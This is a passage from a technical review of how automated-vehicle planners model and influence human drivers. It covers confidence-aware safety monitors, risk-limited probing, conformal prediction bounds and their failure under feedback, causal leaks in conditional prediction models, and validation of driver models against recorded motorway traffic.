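| 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |

The vehicle assigns a probability to each value of $\beta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each probability by how well that value predicted the driver's latest action. Suppose it starts 99.8 per cent sure that $\beta$ is 20 and assigns 0.1 per cent to each of the other two values. Averaged over the three values, the probability that the driver holds speed is 0.07 per cent. A safety filter that ignores actions with a probability below 0.1 per cent then guards only against braking. If the driver now holds speed, the probability that $\beta$ is 20 drops to 7 per cent,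 the probability of holding speed next time rises to 30 per cent, and the filter guards against all three actions again. One surprising action corrects the filter, but the filter was not guarding against that action when it happened.

The lowest $\beta$ that the engineer allows determines how conservative the filter can become. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses one high and one low value, and sets the low one according to the range of human actions the robot should guard against when the model fits badly.

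The 2018 paper compared inferring $\beta$ with two fixed settings. All three performed similarly when the model explained the person's motion well. When the person moved toward a goal or around an obstacle that was missing from the model, inferring $\beta$ gave safer and more efficient robot paths. The paper leaves interaction, where the person also reacts to the robot, to future work.

### A game-theoretic monitor

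*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also models the interaction between the driver and the ego vehicle. Its monitor estimates $\beta$ together with the driver's role, since a driver may either follow the ego vehicle or lead and expect it to follow.

At each update, the monitor drops any sampled driver trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less, then narrows the imagined opponent's range of controls much as SLIDE does. The underlying planner always treats the driver as a follower. At the edge of the avoid set, the monitor switches to the most evasive action.

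The simulations covered merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with three kinds of driver. One played the game as modelled, one played it noisily, and one, standing in for a distracted driver, kept the same controls throughout. The override rate measures how much of the time the monitor was in control:

| Scenario and driver | Override rate, full worst case | Override rate, confidence-aware | Gain in ego reward |
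|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, as modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

No collisions occurred with either monitor, but each row averages only 20 interactions, and 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The pattern of overrides is better evidence. The monitor intervened little with drivers who fitted the model and behaved almost exactly like the worst-case filter with the one who didn't.

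Tian and colleagues then removed only $\beta$. With the distracted driver at the roundabout, the collision rate rose to 25 per cent, which would be five crashes in 20 runs, and the override rate fell to 11.3. The monitor rarely overrode the planner because it modelled a driver who would respond. Keeping $\beta$ but removing the game led to frequent overrides instead. Without interaction, the model treated a driver who was making room as unpredictable, and the override rate was 24.7, no better than the worst case.

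Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between two cars, treating one as the ego vehicle. Their avoid sets were considerably smaller than the worst-case ones, and the recorded drivers entered them less often. On average, the sets were still larger than a set calculated with hindsight from the controls the other driver then used, but they could still have been dangerously small at some moments. The driver model's weights also came from the same dataset as the 200 encounters, which favours a good fit.

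The monitor only falls back to the full worst case if the sampled trajectories include the extremes, because the range of driver actions can't be wider than the samples. The avoid set also covers only the next 2 s, so it can miss later collisions. In the single-lane example from the previous section, a lead driver who brakes fully can force a collision from any gap up to 25 m. But if both cars brake fully, the gap closes by only 8 m in the first 2 s, so a 2 s calculation would treat a 20 m gap as safe.

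### How soon a wrong model shows

An ego vehicle entering the junction at 5 m/s can still stop short during the first 0.7 s. If the response model predicts that the other driver will slow at 1.5 m/s² from the start, but the driver stays at 10 m/s, the predicted and actual speeds differ by about 1 m/s after 0.7 s. Assume that yielding drivers' speeds vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and that non-yielding drivers' speeds vary by the same amount around 10 m/s. The observed speed is then nine times as likely if the driver isn't yielding. If the vehicle initially assigned a 95 per cent probability to a yield, it still assigns 68 per cent at 0.7 s. The probability falls to 50 per cent at 0.8 s, when the vehicle can no longer stop short.

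That example assumes favourable conditions for the monitor. If yielding drivers take a second to react, there is no evidence at 0.7 s of whether a driver will yield, and a faster computer or a better update rule would not produce any.

Until the evidence arrives, the vehicle is protected only against the behaviour it was guarding against at the start, so the starting belief matters as much as the update. If $\beta$ starts low, the vehicle has to keep its backup manoeuvre and will probably creep, as in the 2 m/s approach, but if $\beta$ starts high, it may enter at 5 m/s and detect too late that the human isn't following the model.

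Tian and colleagues' monitor assesses the driver from the last 2 s of driving, the same length as its horizon. At the junction, most of that window would cover the time before the ego vehicle moved, when it was normal for the driver to hold speed. Their simulated drivers also keep one style for the whole run, so the distracted driver's behaviour provides evidence from the start, and no driver in the tests starts to yield and then stops yielding.

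### Steering drivers under a risk limit

A planner can also try to get the evidence sooner by provoking a reaction. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, describe a planner that makes small movements to find out what another driver intends and to encourage that driver to yield, subject to a limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

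CVaR is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. With $S$ simulated futures, sorted from the most costly down, and a fraction $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} J^{(s)}, \qquad m = \lceil \alpha S \rceil$$

The planner uses 100 futures and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, so it averages the costs of the five worst. Suppose that 95 futures have zero cost and the other five have costs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The ordinary average is only 2, while the CVaR is 40. CVaR also distinguishes a worst case of 100 from one of 1,000, which a rule that only limited how often the cost exceeded some threshold would not.

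The planner assigns probabilities to intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and to different ways of carrying out each one, such as braking gradually or suddenly. It favours actions that should make these probabilities less evenly spread, and actions that bring the expected motion close to a target that engineers consider safe and cooperative. The CVaR limit applies separately to each combination of intention and style with a probability above one in 100,000. This is sensible because the risk from an unlikely but aggressive driver isn't averaged with the risk from more likely behaviour.

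The algorithm partly undoes this in its last step. It finds the best action for each combination, then applies the average of those actions, weighted by probability. At the junction, it might estimate an 80 per cent chance of a yield, where the best action is to accelerate at 1 m/s², and a 20 per cent chance of no yield, where the best action is to brake at 5 m/s². The weighted average is to brake at 0.2 m/s², which neither clears the conflict area quickly nor stops the car short of it. As written, the algorithm does not check the averaged action against any of the limits.

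In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the planner succeeded in 96 per cent of lane merges and 94 per cent of crossings at an intersection without signals. The probing planner by Wang and colleagues, which estimates a driver's desired speed, succeeded in 82 and 78 per cent. Two other baselines fell in between. The new planner merged in 2.0 s on average, against 4.7 to 6.8 s for the baselines, and left smaller gaps. The 20 failed merges and 30 failed crossings include both crashes and unfinished manoeuvres, which the results do not separate. The settings reported are those that performed best across the runs. Real drivers would probably be harder to influence than the simulated ones, which reacted predictably to the probes.

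Chakravarty and colleagues write that the risk limit keeps probing "within human risk tolerance", but the driver being probed sets neither the costs nor the threshold. The costs come from futures that the ego vehicle simulates, and an engineer sets the threshold. The driver following 8 m behind, who hit the braking car in the earlier example, counts only if the simulated futures include that driver and the cost includes that crash. The calculated risk also depends on which futures are sampled. If one driver in 100 brakes too late, 37 per cent of batches of 100 futures contain no such driver, and the calculated CVaR is then too low.

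A vehicle that probes another driver must move before it learns anything from the probe, so it estimates the risk of that movement using the same beliefs the movement is supposed to correct. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in dense, very fast traffic, probes may fail to reveal that a driver is aggressive. The ego vehicle then mispredicts the driver's behaviour, commits to an unsafe path and sometimes crashes.

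### Conformal prediction

CVaR is calculated from the futures that a model predicts, which may not resemble what happens. Conformal prediction uses the model's actual errors and assumes nothing about how good the model is.

Suppose that engineers record 99 encounters. For each one they note the error, meaning the largest distance between where the model predicted the other car would be and where it was. They want a bound that a new error will exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. They sort the 99 errors and take the one in position

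$$k = \lceil (99 + 1) \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$$

The bound is the 95th smallest error. If it is 1 m, the planner keeps an extra metre away from the predicted path.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof, which ranks the new error together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error, so the bound holds with 95 per cent probability. The argument also works for a bad model, but the bound is then large.

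A low miss rate requires a lot of data. With only 18 errors, the rule sets the bound at the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite. In general, a miss rate of one in $N$ requires at least $N - 1$ encounters. For one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 encounters, and with exactly that many, the bound is the largest recorded error.

The 95 per cent is an average over both the calibration sets that engineers might have collected and the drivers. About one in 40 calibration sets of 99 encounters gives a bound that covers fewer than 90 per cent of new encounters. If 5 per cent of drivers are looking at their phones, the bound can fail for every one of them and still meet its target. A miss may be harmless, depending on the direction in which the driver leaves the predicted region, but the guarantee does not show which misses are harmless.

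*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) applies the method to the plan that a planner actually selects. Chang and Ahmed let the planner choose, record how far the predicted clearance exceeded the real clearance for the chosen plan, and calibrate on that difference. As the first section explained, searching for the best plan favours plans whose scores are too high. Because the errors are measured on the plan chosen by the search, they already include any excess optimism the search introduces.

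The method was tested on 300 recorded driving sessions, with a target miss rate of 10 per cent. When the planner relied on a single predicted future, the method had to subtract 1.43 m from each predicted clearance, and 68.7 per cent of plans still had a guaranteed clearance of zero or more. When the planner used the average of the worst predicted clearances (CVaR applied to distance), the method had to subtract only 0.03 m, and 87.3 per cent of plans met that condition. The real clearance was at least as large as the guaranteed one in 93.3 to 96.7 per cent of cases.

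The road users in the recordings behind those figures were responding to the vehicle that made the recording, not to the plan under test. The calibration therefore accounts for errors from the search but not for differences in how people would respond to another vehicle, which matter for an influence-aware planner.

### When the bound changes the behaviour

The ranking proof holds only if the old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. A new planner, or even a new bound for the same planner, can violate this condition.

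Suppose that the ego vehicle crept into the junction at 2 m/s in all 99 encounters. Most drivers carried on, and the bound on prediction error was 1 m. The planner now relies on that bound to enter at 5 m/s. Some drivers brake hard, others swerve or hold their speed, and the errors grow. The hundredth error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If every new error is larger than all the old ones, the bound contains none of them, even though the engineers did the calibration correctly. Collecting new errors at 5 m/s gives a new bound and therefore a new plan, which changes the drivers' behaviour again.

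Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles that avoid one another. They compared calibrating once with their own method, which deploys the planner, measures the errors, moves the bound most of the way to its new value, and repeats until the bound settles. A second version also retrained the predictor each time. The table shows how often the other vehicle was outside the predicted region:

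| Method | Two vehicles, target at most 15% | Three vehicles, target at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.30% | 40.40% |
| Repeat calibration | 12.35% | 11.03% |
| Repeat calibration and retrain | 4.10% | 7.10% |

Calibrating only once produced a bound that was far too large with two vehicles, and the ego vehicle sometimes reached a deadlock. With three vehicles, the error was in the opposite direction, and the region missed four times as often as intended. An engineer could not have predicted the direction from the calibration data, which looked equally good in both cases.

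The repeated method missed its three-vehicle target slightly, and its bound began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. They prove that the process settles if each change in the bound leads to a smaller change in the next one. The safety guarantee applies only once the process has settled, so on a real road it wouldn't cover the people encountered in earlier rounds. Each round in these tests used 250 trajectories. In the two-vehicle test with retraining, the first round missed 16 per cent of the time and had collisions in 3 per cent of runs.

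Huang and colleagues move the rounds into a simulator on board the robot. Before acting, the robot simulates a crowd that responds to its current plan, measures its predictor's errors on that crowd, adjusts its safety margins and plans again. No real people are exposed to the early rounds. But the guarantee now applies to the simulated people, who all cooperate by following a standard rule for avoiding collisions. None of them is looking at a phone, for example, so the method requires trust in the simulator instead of the predictor.

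Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee that survives each change of plan. They widen the bound in advance by the most that other people could react to the change:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + L\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

Here $q$ is the bound calculated from errors under the old plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $L$ limits how far other people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the ego vehicle's controls. Because the new plan depends on the new bound, the two are solved for together. Suppose that the current bound is 2 m, the measured errors would justify 1 m, and each metre of change in the bound can shift other people by at most 0.5 m. The new bound is then 1.33 m, which is the 1 m justified by the measured errors plus 0.33 m for the shift that the 0.67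 m reduction could cause.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target was to keep the pedestrian inside the predicted region 90 per cent of the time. The widened bound met the target throughout while shrinking from a cautious start to about 0.78 m. Recalibrating after each round without widening let coverage fall to almost zero in the early rounds and then recover. Calibrating only once gave a bound of about 0.54 m, and coverage fell to almost zero. In a second test, with quadcopters, none of the methods caused a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft, which had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the bound.

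The guarantee depends on $L$, and there may be no useful value of $L$ for human drivers. A small difference in another car's speed can change whether a driver yields. Suppose that a driver slows at 1.5 m/s² for a car entering at 5 m/s but holds speed for one entering at 4.9 m/s. After 2.5 s, that 0.1 m/s difference has changed the driver's position by 4.7 m. $L$ would have to be at least 47 m for each m/s, and going from 2 m/s to 5 m/s would add 141 m to the bound. Engineers can estimate $L$ from data, as the paper allows, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate. The method also needs an initial bound that is already safe.

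Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same kind of widening for teams of cooperating robots. They derive the limits on each robot's reaction from the equations of its motion and control software. This method suits robots whose designers have those equations, but no equivalent equations exist for the driver of another car.

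Other changes between calibration and deployment cause the same problem. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility, social norms and the way agents affect one another, and allows for a measured distance between the old and new conditions. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. If it is at most 0.03, a 95 per cent bound still covers at least 92 per cent of cases. That may be tolerable for comfort, but for a failure rate of one in a million, engineers would have to show that the total variation was less than about one in a million.

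Unlike these repairs, adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound to what an individual driver is doing at that moment, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. Huang and colleagues point out that its guarantee covers only the long-run average. At a 5 per cent miss rate, the prediction region may be wrong for an average of three minutes in every hour, and those minutes could coincide with entries into junctions.

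An engineer could instead use a fixed bound as an alarm, so that the backup manoeuvre starts when the driver is more than this bound from the predicted position. At the junction, a driver who holds 10 m/s when the model predicted gentle braking is 1 m from the predicted position after 1.15 s. With a 1 m bound, the alarm comes almost half a second after the last chance to stop. For the alarm to come in time, the bound would have to be less than 0.37 m, and the model would have to predict the positions of 95 in 100 drivers to within that bound.

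## Testing response models against recorded traffic

Engineers usually check a response model's accuracy on recorded traffic, which is plentiful and puts nobody at risk. They feed the model the first few seconds of a recording, let it predict the next few, and compare the prediction with what the driver did.

### How engineers score predictions

Write $\hat y_t$ for the driver's predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ for the real one. The two most common scores are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

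$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T \rVert$$

Many models produce several possible futures, each with a probability. Engineers either weight each future's error by its probability or count only the closest future, which gives the minimum ADE. They can also measure the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigned to the path the driver took. Papers usually report its negative logarithm, so lower is better.

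These scores can be the same for a dangerous error and a harmless one. Suppose that the ego vehicle enters the junction at 5 m/s and the model predicts that a driver approaching at 10 m/s will slow at 1.5 m/s². If the driver instead brakes at 3 m/s² or holds 10 m/s, the predicted position is off by 6.75 m after 3 s and the ADE is 2.25 m in either case. By then, the braking driver is still 8.5 m short of the conflict area, while the driver who held speed has hit the ego vehicle.

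Averaging over many drivers hides the crash almost completely. If the model mispredicts only the one driver in 100 who holds speed and predicts the other 99 perfectly, the mean final displacement error (FDE) is less than 7 cm. The minimum average displacement error (ADE) can hide the crash altogether, because it scores only the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one, regardless of its probability. A model that includes "holds speed" among its predictions therefore gets full credit, even if it assigns that future a probability of one in a million and the planner ignores it.

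An influence-aware planner needs a model that also takes the ego vehicle's plan as an input. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained such a model on 19 million recorded scenarios, or 18 years of continuous driving. Most of the team worked at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles. The model receives 2 s of history and predicts the next 15 s. In most training examples it also receives the path that one other vehicle later took, which stands in for an ego plan.

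On more than eight million pairs of vehicles, this extra input cut the probability-weighted error from 3.49 m to 3.14 m (10 per cent), but the minimum ADE by only 3 per cent. The model clearly uses the information about the future, as Tolstaya and colleagues conclude from the 10 per cent reduction. But the other vehicle's path could improve a prediction either because the driver had to respond to it or because it indicates what the driver was going to do anyway.

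### What the ego vehicle's path gives away

Suppose engineers record 100 approaches to the junction. In 40 of them, the other driver waves the ego vehicle through, but the response model's inputs don't include the wave.

| | Driver waves | Driver doesn't wave |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 40 | 60 |
| Ego vehicle enters at 5 m/s | 36 | 4 |
| Driver then yields | 36 | 1 |

The ego vehicle entered 40 times and the driver yielded 37 times, so the conditional prediction is that 92.5 per cent of drivers yield to a 5 m/s entry. If the planner makes the vehicle enter every time, the 40 drivers who wave still yield. If the other 60 behave like the four in the recordings, 15 of them also yield. The planner needs this interventional prediction, which is 55 per cent.

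Engineers who compare response models on the recordings would choose the wrong one. On the 40 recorded entries, a model that predicts 92.5 per cent has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts 55 per cent, and a lower score is better. More data of the same kind would only make engineers more confident in the first model.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) describes the same problem in terms of time. A conditional model treats the ego vehicle's whole path as observed, so it predicts how another driver would act if they already knew that path, whereas a real driver sees it only as it unfolds.

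In the toy example, two cars approach a crossing point, each 15 m away from it. The human-driven car travels at 8 m/s and the ego vehicle at 5 m/s. Both normally follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model with random variation in their acceleration. At each moment, the car that would arrive sooner at its current speed has priority, and the other aims to stop at the crossing point. The ego vehicle then departs from this rule and accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, whatever the human does.

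At first, the human would reach the crossing point after 1.9 s and the ego vehicle after 3 s, so the human has priority and no reason to brake. If the human holds 8 m/s, the ego vehicle does not gain priority until 0.75 s have passed. The human is then 9 m from the crossing point and has to brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop there. If the human does not brake, the two cars reach the point about an eighth of a second apart.

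Tang and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction using 10,000 simulation runs. According to the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the ego vehicle carried out the plan, some human drivers did not yield, those who did yield started braking much later than predicted, and some runs ended in a collision.

The formulas show where the false confidence comes from. Write $x^H_t$ and $x^E_t$ for the position and speed of the human-driven car and the ego vehicle at step $t$. If the ego vehicle is made to follow a path, which the notation marks with "do", the probability of a human response is

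$$P\big(x^H_{1:T} \mid \text{do}(x^E_{1:T})\big) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P\big(x^H_{t+1} \mid x^H_t, x^E_t\big)$$

Each factor describes a driver reacting to the current situation. The conditional probability contains an extra factor at every step:

$$P\big(x^H_{1:T} \mid x^E_{1:T}\big) \propto \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P\big(x^H_{t+1} \mid x^H_t, x^E_t\big)\, P\big(x^E_{t+1} \mid x^H_t, x^E_t\big)$$

The extra factor is the probability that an ordinary driver in the ego vehicle's place would have made that move. Ordinary drivers rarely accelerate hard towards a car that has priority unless that car is already slowing. The factor therefore gives most of the weight to the few runs in which the human driver with priority happened to slow down early.

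### A test for hints from the future

Engineers can check for part of this fault without a road test. A driver's actions over the next 2 s cannot depend on what the ego vehicle does 4 s from now, because that hasn't happened yet. If giving a model the later part of the ego path improves its prediction of those first 2 s, the model is using that part of the path as a clue to the driver's actions, not as a cause of them.

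Tang and colleagues applied this test to Trajectron++, a published prediction model, on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They split each 6 s ego path into three equal segments and measured how much each segment helped the model predict the other road user's first 2 s. Their measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors:

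$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \Big[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n = 3$ segments. The function $\nu(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it receives the real segments in $S$ and plausible substitutes, generated by a second model, for the others. The formula averages the improvement from adding segment $i$ over every combination of the other segments. This averaging matters when two segments contain the same information. Suppose the error falls by 2 cm whether the model receives the real second segment, the real third segment, or both. Replacing only one of them would leave the error unchanged, but the Shapley value credits each with 1 cm.

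The leak in Trajectron++ comes from how it represents intentions. Before it generates a path, it samples a hidden variable that captures roughly what kind of manoeuvre the road user will make. It chooses this variable using a summary of the entire ego path, including the part that lies in the future. Tang and colleagues built a second version without this input, so that the ego path reaches the prediction only one step at a time. The average credits, measured as reductions in ADE, were as follows:

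| Part of the ego path | Original model | Version without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 1.48 cm | 0.53 cm |
| 2–4 s | 0.49 cm | 0.00 cm |
| 4–6 s | 0.44 cm | 0.00 cm |

In the original model, almost two-fifths of the benefit came from parts of the path that no driver could have seen yet. These differences of a centimetre or two are averages over ordinary traffic, in which most road users barely interact, so they can hide larger differences in individual cases. The credit for the 2–4 s segment, for example, had a standard deviation of 4.4 cm, nine times its mean. Tang and colleagues warn that the bias would show mainly in the small share of highly interactive situations, where an influence-aware planner also uses the response model most.

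The ordinary scores would not have led anyone to the fault:

| Model | Minimum ADE | Minimum FDE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ego path | 1.73 m | 4.02 m | 1.86 |
| Original, with the leak | 1.61 m | 3.76 m | 1.61 |
| Without the leak | 1.61 m | 3.72 m | 1.77 |

The faulty model clearly has the best likelihood of the three. Tang and colleagues argue that a conditional model will always score best if accuracy on recorded data is the only criterion, because the recordings are samples from the conditional distribution. Their distance scores don't support this, since the faulty and corrected versions are nearly equal and the corrected one has a slightly lower FDE. This is probably because the minimum scores ignore how the model divides probability among its predicted futures, which a hint about intentions would affect most. Tang and colleagues propose that a benchmark should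 admit only models whose Shapley values for the later segments are close to zero, and then compare their accuracy.

A model can pass this test and still be wrong about influence. In the example with the waving drivers, the driver waves, the ego vehicle sets off, and then the driver slows. The test detects no error because the ego vehicle moves before the driver slows, but the model still attributes the slowing to the ego vehicle, even though the driver had already decided to slow. Tolstaya and colleagues found a similar case in their results, in which two cars in parallel lanes slowed for the same traffic light. They acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlation from causation.

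Hand-written response models can contain the same error. The merging planner in Isele's *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the ego vehicle were absent and attributes any deviation from that prediction to the ego vehicle. Isele notes that a real driver may be braking for a car three places ahead, but treats the assumption as a useful approximation. The planner also requires an exit from every attempted merge, which limits the damage from responses it has predicted, but Isele warns that unpredicted responses may still be dangerous.

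Tang and colleagues call the correct order of events only a basic requirement. A planner may query the model with any plan, including plans unlike anything in the recordings, and could exploit the model's errors on them. Tang and colleagues recommend a detector that flags unfamiliar plans, and Tolstaya and colleagues similarly suggest checking how probable a candidate path is before relying on the prediction for it. Such a check would flag a 15 m/s entry, which no one has ever made, but not the 5 m/s entry at the junction, which the ego vehicle made in 40 of the 100 recorded approaches. The recordings contain no case of that entry with a driver who hasn't waved, but the detector would miss this gap because, like the model, it has no data on waves.

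### Checking a driver model on German motorways

Engineers can check whether a model drives like a person at all before asking how well it captures influence. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, found no such check against natural driving for two of the most common models in influence-aware planners, the IDM and the reward-maximising driver of the 2016 planner. They tested the 2018 version of the second model, published by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues.

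The test used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, made without the drivers' knowledge. The model's reward has four terms, for preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and none of these terms accounts for that, so Siebinga and colleagues used only the 5,581 lane changes to the left.

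Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases, nearly always when the weights would have rewarded the driver for departing from the preferred speed, which was set to the highest speed in that driver's recording. This left 3,279 simulated drivers, or agents. Each one drove through the scene that had supplied its weights, with perfect knowledge of where the other vehicles would go, so the conditions were unusually favourable to the model.

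The validation has two stages. The tactical stage compares the agent's choice of manoeuvre with the human's. The operational stage compares how they carried it out, such as how much room they left, and covers only agents that behaved plausibly in the first stage. Separating the stages prevents a crash from being scored as a small error, which could happen if displacement were the only measure, because an agent that drifts half a metre sideways into a car in the next lane has a displacement error of only half a metre.

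All 3,279 human drivers had changed lanes. The agents did the following:

| Agent's manoeuvre | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The agents that did change lanes did so with a much shorter time to collision than the humans. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. When the vehicles crossed the lane marking, the inverse of this time averaged 0.19 per second for the humans and 0.47 for the agents, which correspond to about 5.3 s and 2.1 s. The agents that stayed in lane mostly tailgated, whereas human drivers let the gap grow and shrink around a preferred distance.

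Siebinga and colleagues inspected individual cases and traced many of the collisions to the term for avoiding other vehicles. This term penalises closeness within a zone of fixed size around each vehicle. A human who moves into the left lane to overtake often enters the zone of a car already there, even when driving carefully. The fitting procedure can match this behaviour only by giving the term a low weight, as if the driver cared little about collisions. This makes the model worse, because the agent then stays in its lane, where the penalty is lower, and eventually drives into the vehicle ahead.

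These results do not show that the original planner mispredicts 60 per cent of drivers, because the agents tested planned only 0.2 s ahead. They looked five steps ahead, as in the original, but each step lasted 0.04 s to match the recordings. An agent closing on a lorry at 10 m/s needs 1.5 s of the hardest braking the study allowed, so with such a short horizon it depends on the collision penalty becoming strong early enough. Siebinga and colleagues left longer horizons to future work. They also acknowledge that fitting each agent to a single lane change is a limitation, but argue that more data would help little because the fault lies in the reward's terms. Their argument is convincing for the collisions they traced, but they inspected only a selection.

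Every recorded driver changed lanes, so the test also couldn't measure how often the model wrongly predicts a lane change. Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a planner either, so they couldn't say which errors would cause harm. A planner that wrongly predicts that other drivers will cut in recklessly may only be too timid, but one that wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in lane may accelerate into the space that driver is about to take. Even passing both stages would only show that a model imitates drivers in the situations where they were recorded, and a planner meant to change what drivers do needs more than that.

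### How a planner selects its model's errors

All the scores so far average over many recorded paths, but the planner acts only on the prediction for the plan it chooses. This difference matters even if the model is unbiased.

Suppose that the planner compares ten plans, each with a true collision risk of 1 per cent. The model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The average of the ten estimates is then about 1 per cent, as it should be. But the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of ten normal errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The chosen plan's estimated risk therefore averages

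$$1\% - 1.54 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.23\%$$

while its true risk is still 1 per cent, over four times as high. With two plans to choose from, the average would be 0.72 per cent, and with five it would be 0.42 per cent. A more thorough search makes the estimate worse.

Independent errors are an extreme assumption, because a model that underestimates the risk of entering at 5 m/s will probably underestimate it at 4.9 m/s too. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest estimate averages about 0.6 per cent. An error common to all ten plans doesn't affect the choice between them, but it does affect the decision whether to go at all.

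The planner also prefers plans that the model knows little about. Suppose that nine plans are as before, but the tenth has a true risk of 3 per cent and rarely occurs in the recordings, so the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points. The tenth plan then has the lowest estimate about 9 per cent of the time. If the model knew it as well as the others, the planner would almost never choose it. (A real risk estimate can't fall below zero, so normal errors are only a rough description here.)

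Testing the model on recorded plans would miss this, because people chose those plans without consulting the model. Engineers have to let the planner choose a plan and then compare the model's prediction for it with what happens, as Chang and Ahmed did for their conformal bound. Recorded traffic allows this comparison only when the planner chooses what the recorded driver did. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that recordings contain outcomes only for the actions someone took.

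### Thirteen futures for each situation

A simulator can supply the outcomes that recorded traffic lacks. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) describes a dataset, built in the CARLA driving simulator, in which each situation has 13 futures. In one, an expert controller with full access to the simulation drives normally. In each of the other 12, the ego vehicle accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right at one of three strengths for 2.5 s, and then the expert takes over again.

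Khanzada and colleagues started with 2,467 groups of runs and kept 606. They discarded most of the rest because the set of 13 runs was incomplete or the vehicle had not carried out the intended action. They then trained models to predict the ego vehicle's path and six other quantities, including its smallest distance from other road users. On 87 situations held out for testing, the average displacement error was 4.90 m for a model given only the proposed action, 4.24 m for one given only the preceding seconds, and 2.20 m for one given both. This is an error in the ego vehicle's path, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts other people's responses. All the models did poorly on time to collision, which depends directly on those responses.

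Because every outcome is known, Khanzada and colleagues could look up the result of whichever of the 13 actions the model chose. They scored actions on distance from other road users, progress and comfort. The model's choices scored 0.570 on average, compared with 0.536 for always following the expert and 0.611 for the best action in each situation. But the model's choices also brought the ego vehicle an average of 3.3 cm closer to other road users than the expert's did. Khanzada and colleagues had decided in advance that this distance must not shrink, so the model failed. They don't know whether 3.3 cm matters, because they did not measure how much the distance varies when the same action is repeated.

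They then added a guard against overestimated distances. For each of 88 validation situations, they found the model's largest overestimate across the 12 interventions, and they set the safety margin at roughly the 95th percentile of these values, which was 7.54 m. Using the largest overestimate protects against a planner that selects interventions because the model overestimates their distances. The margin covered the error for all 12 interventions in 95 per cent of situations, but the guard then rejected every intervention, so the vehicle always followed the expert.

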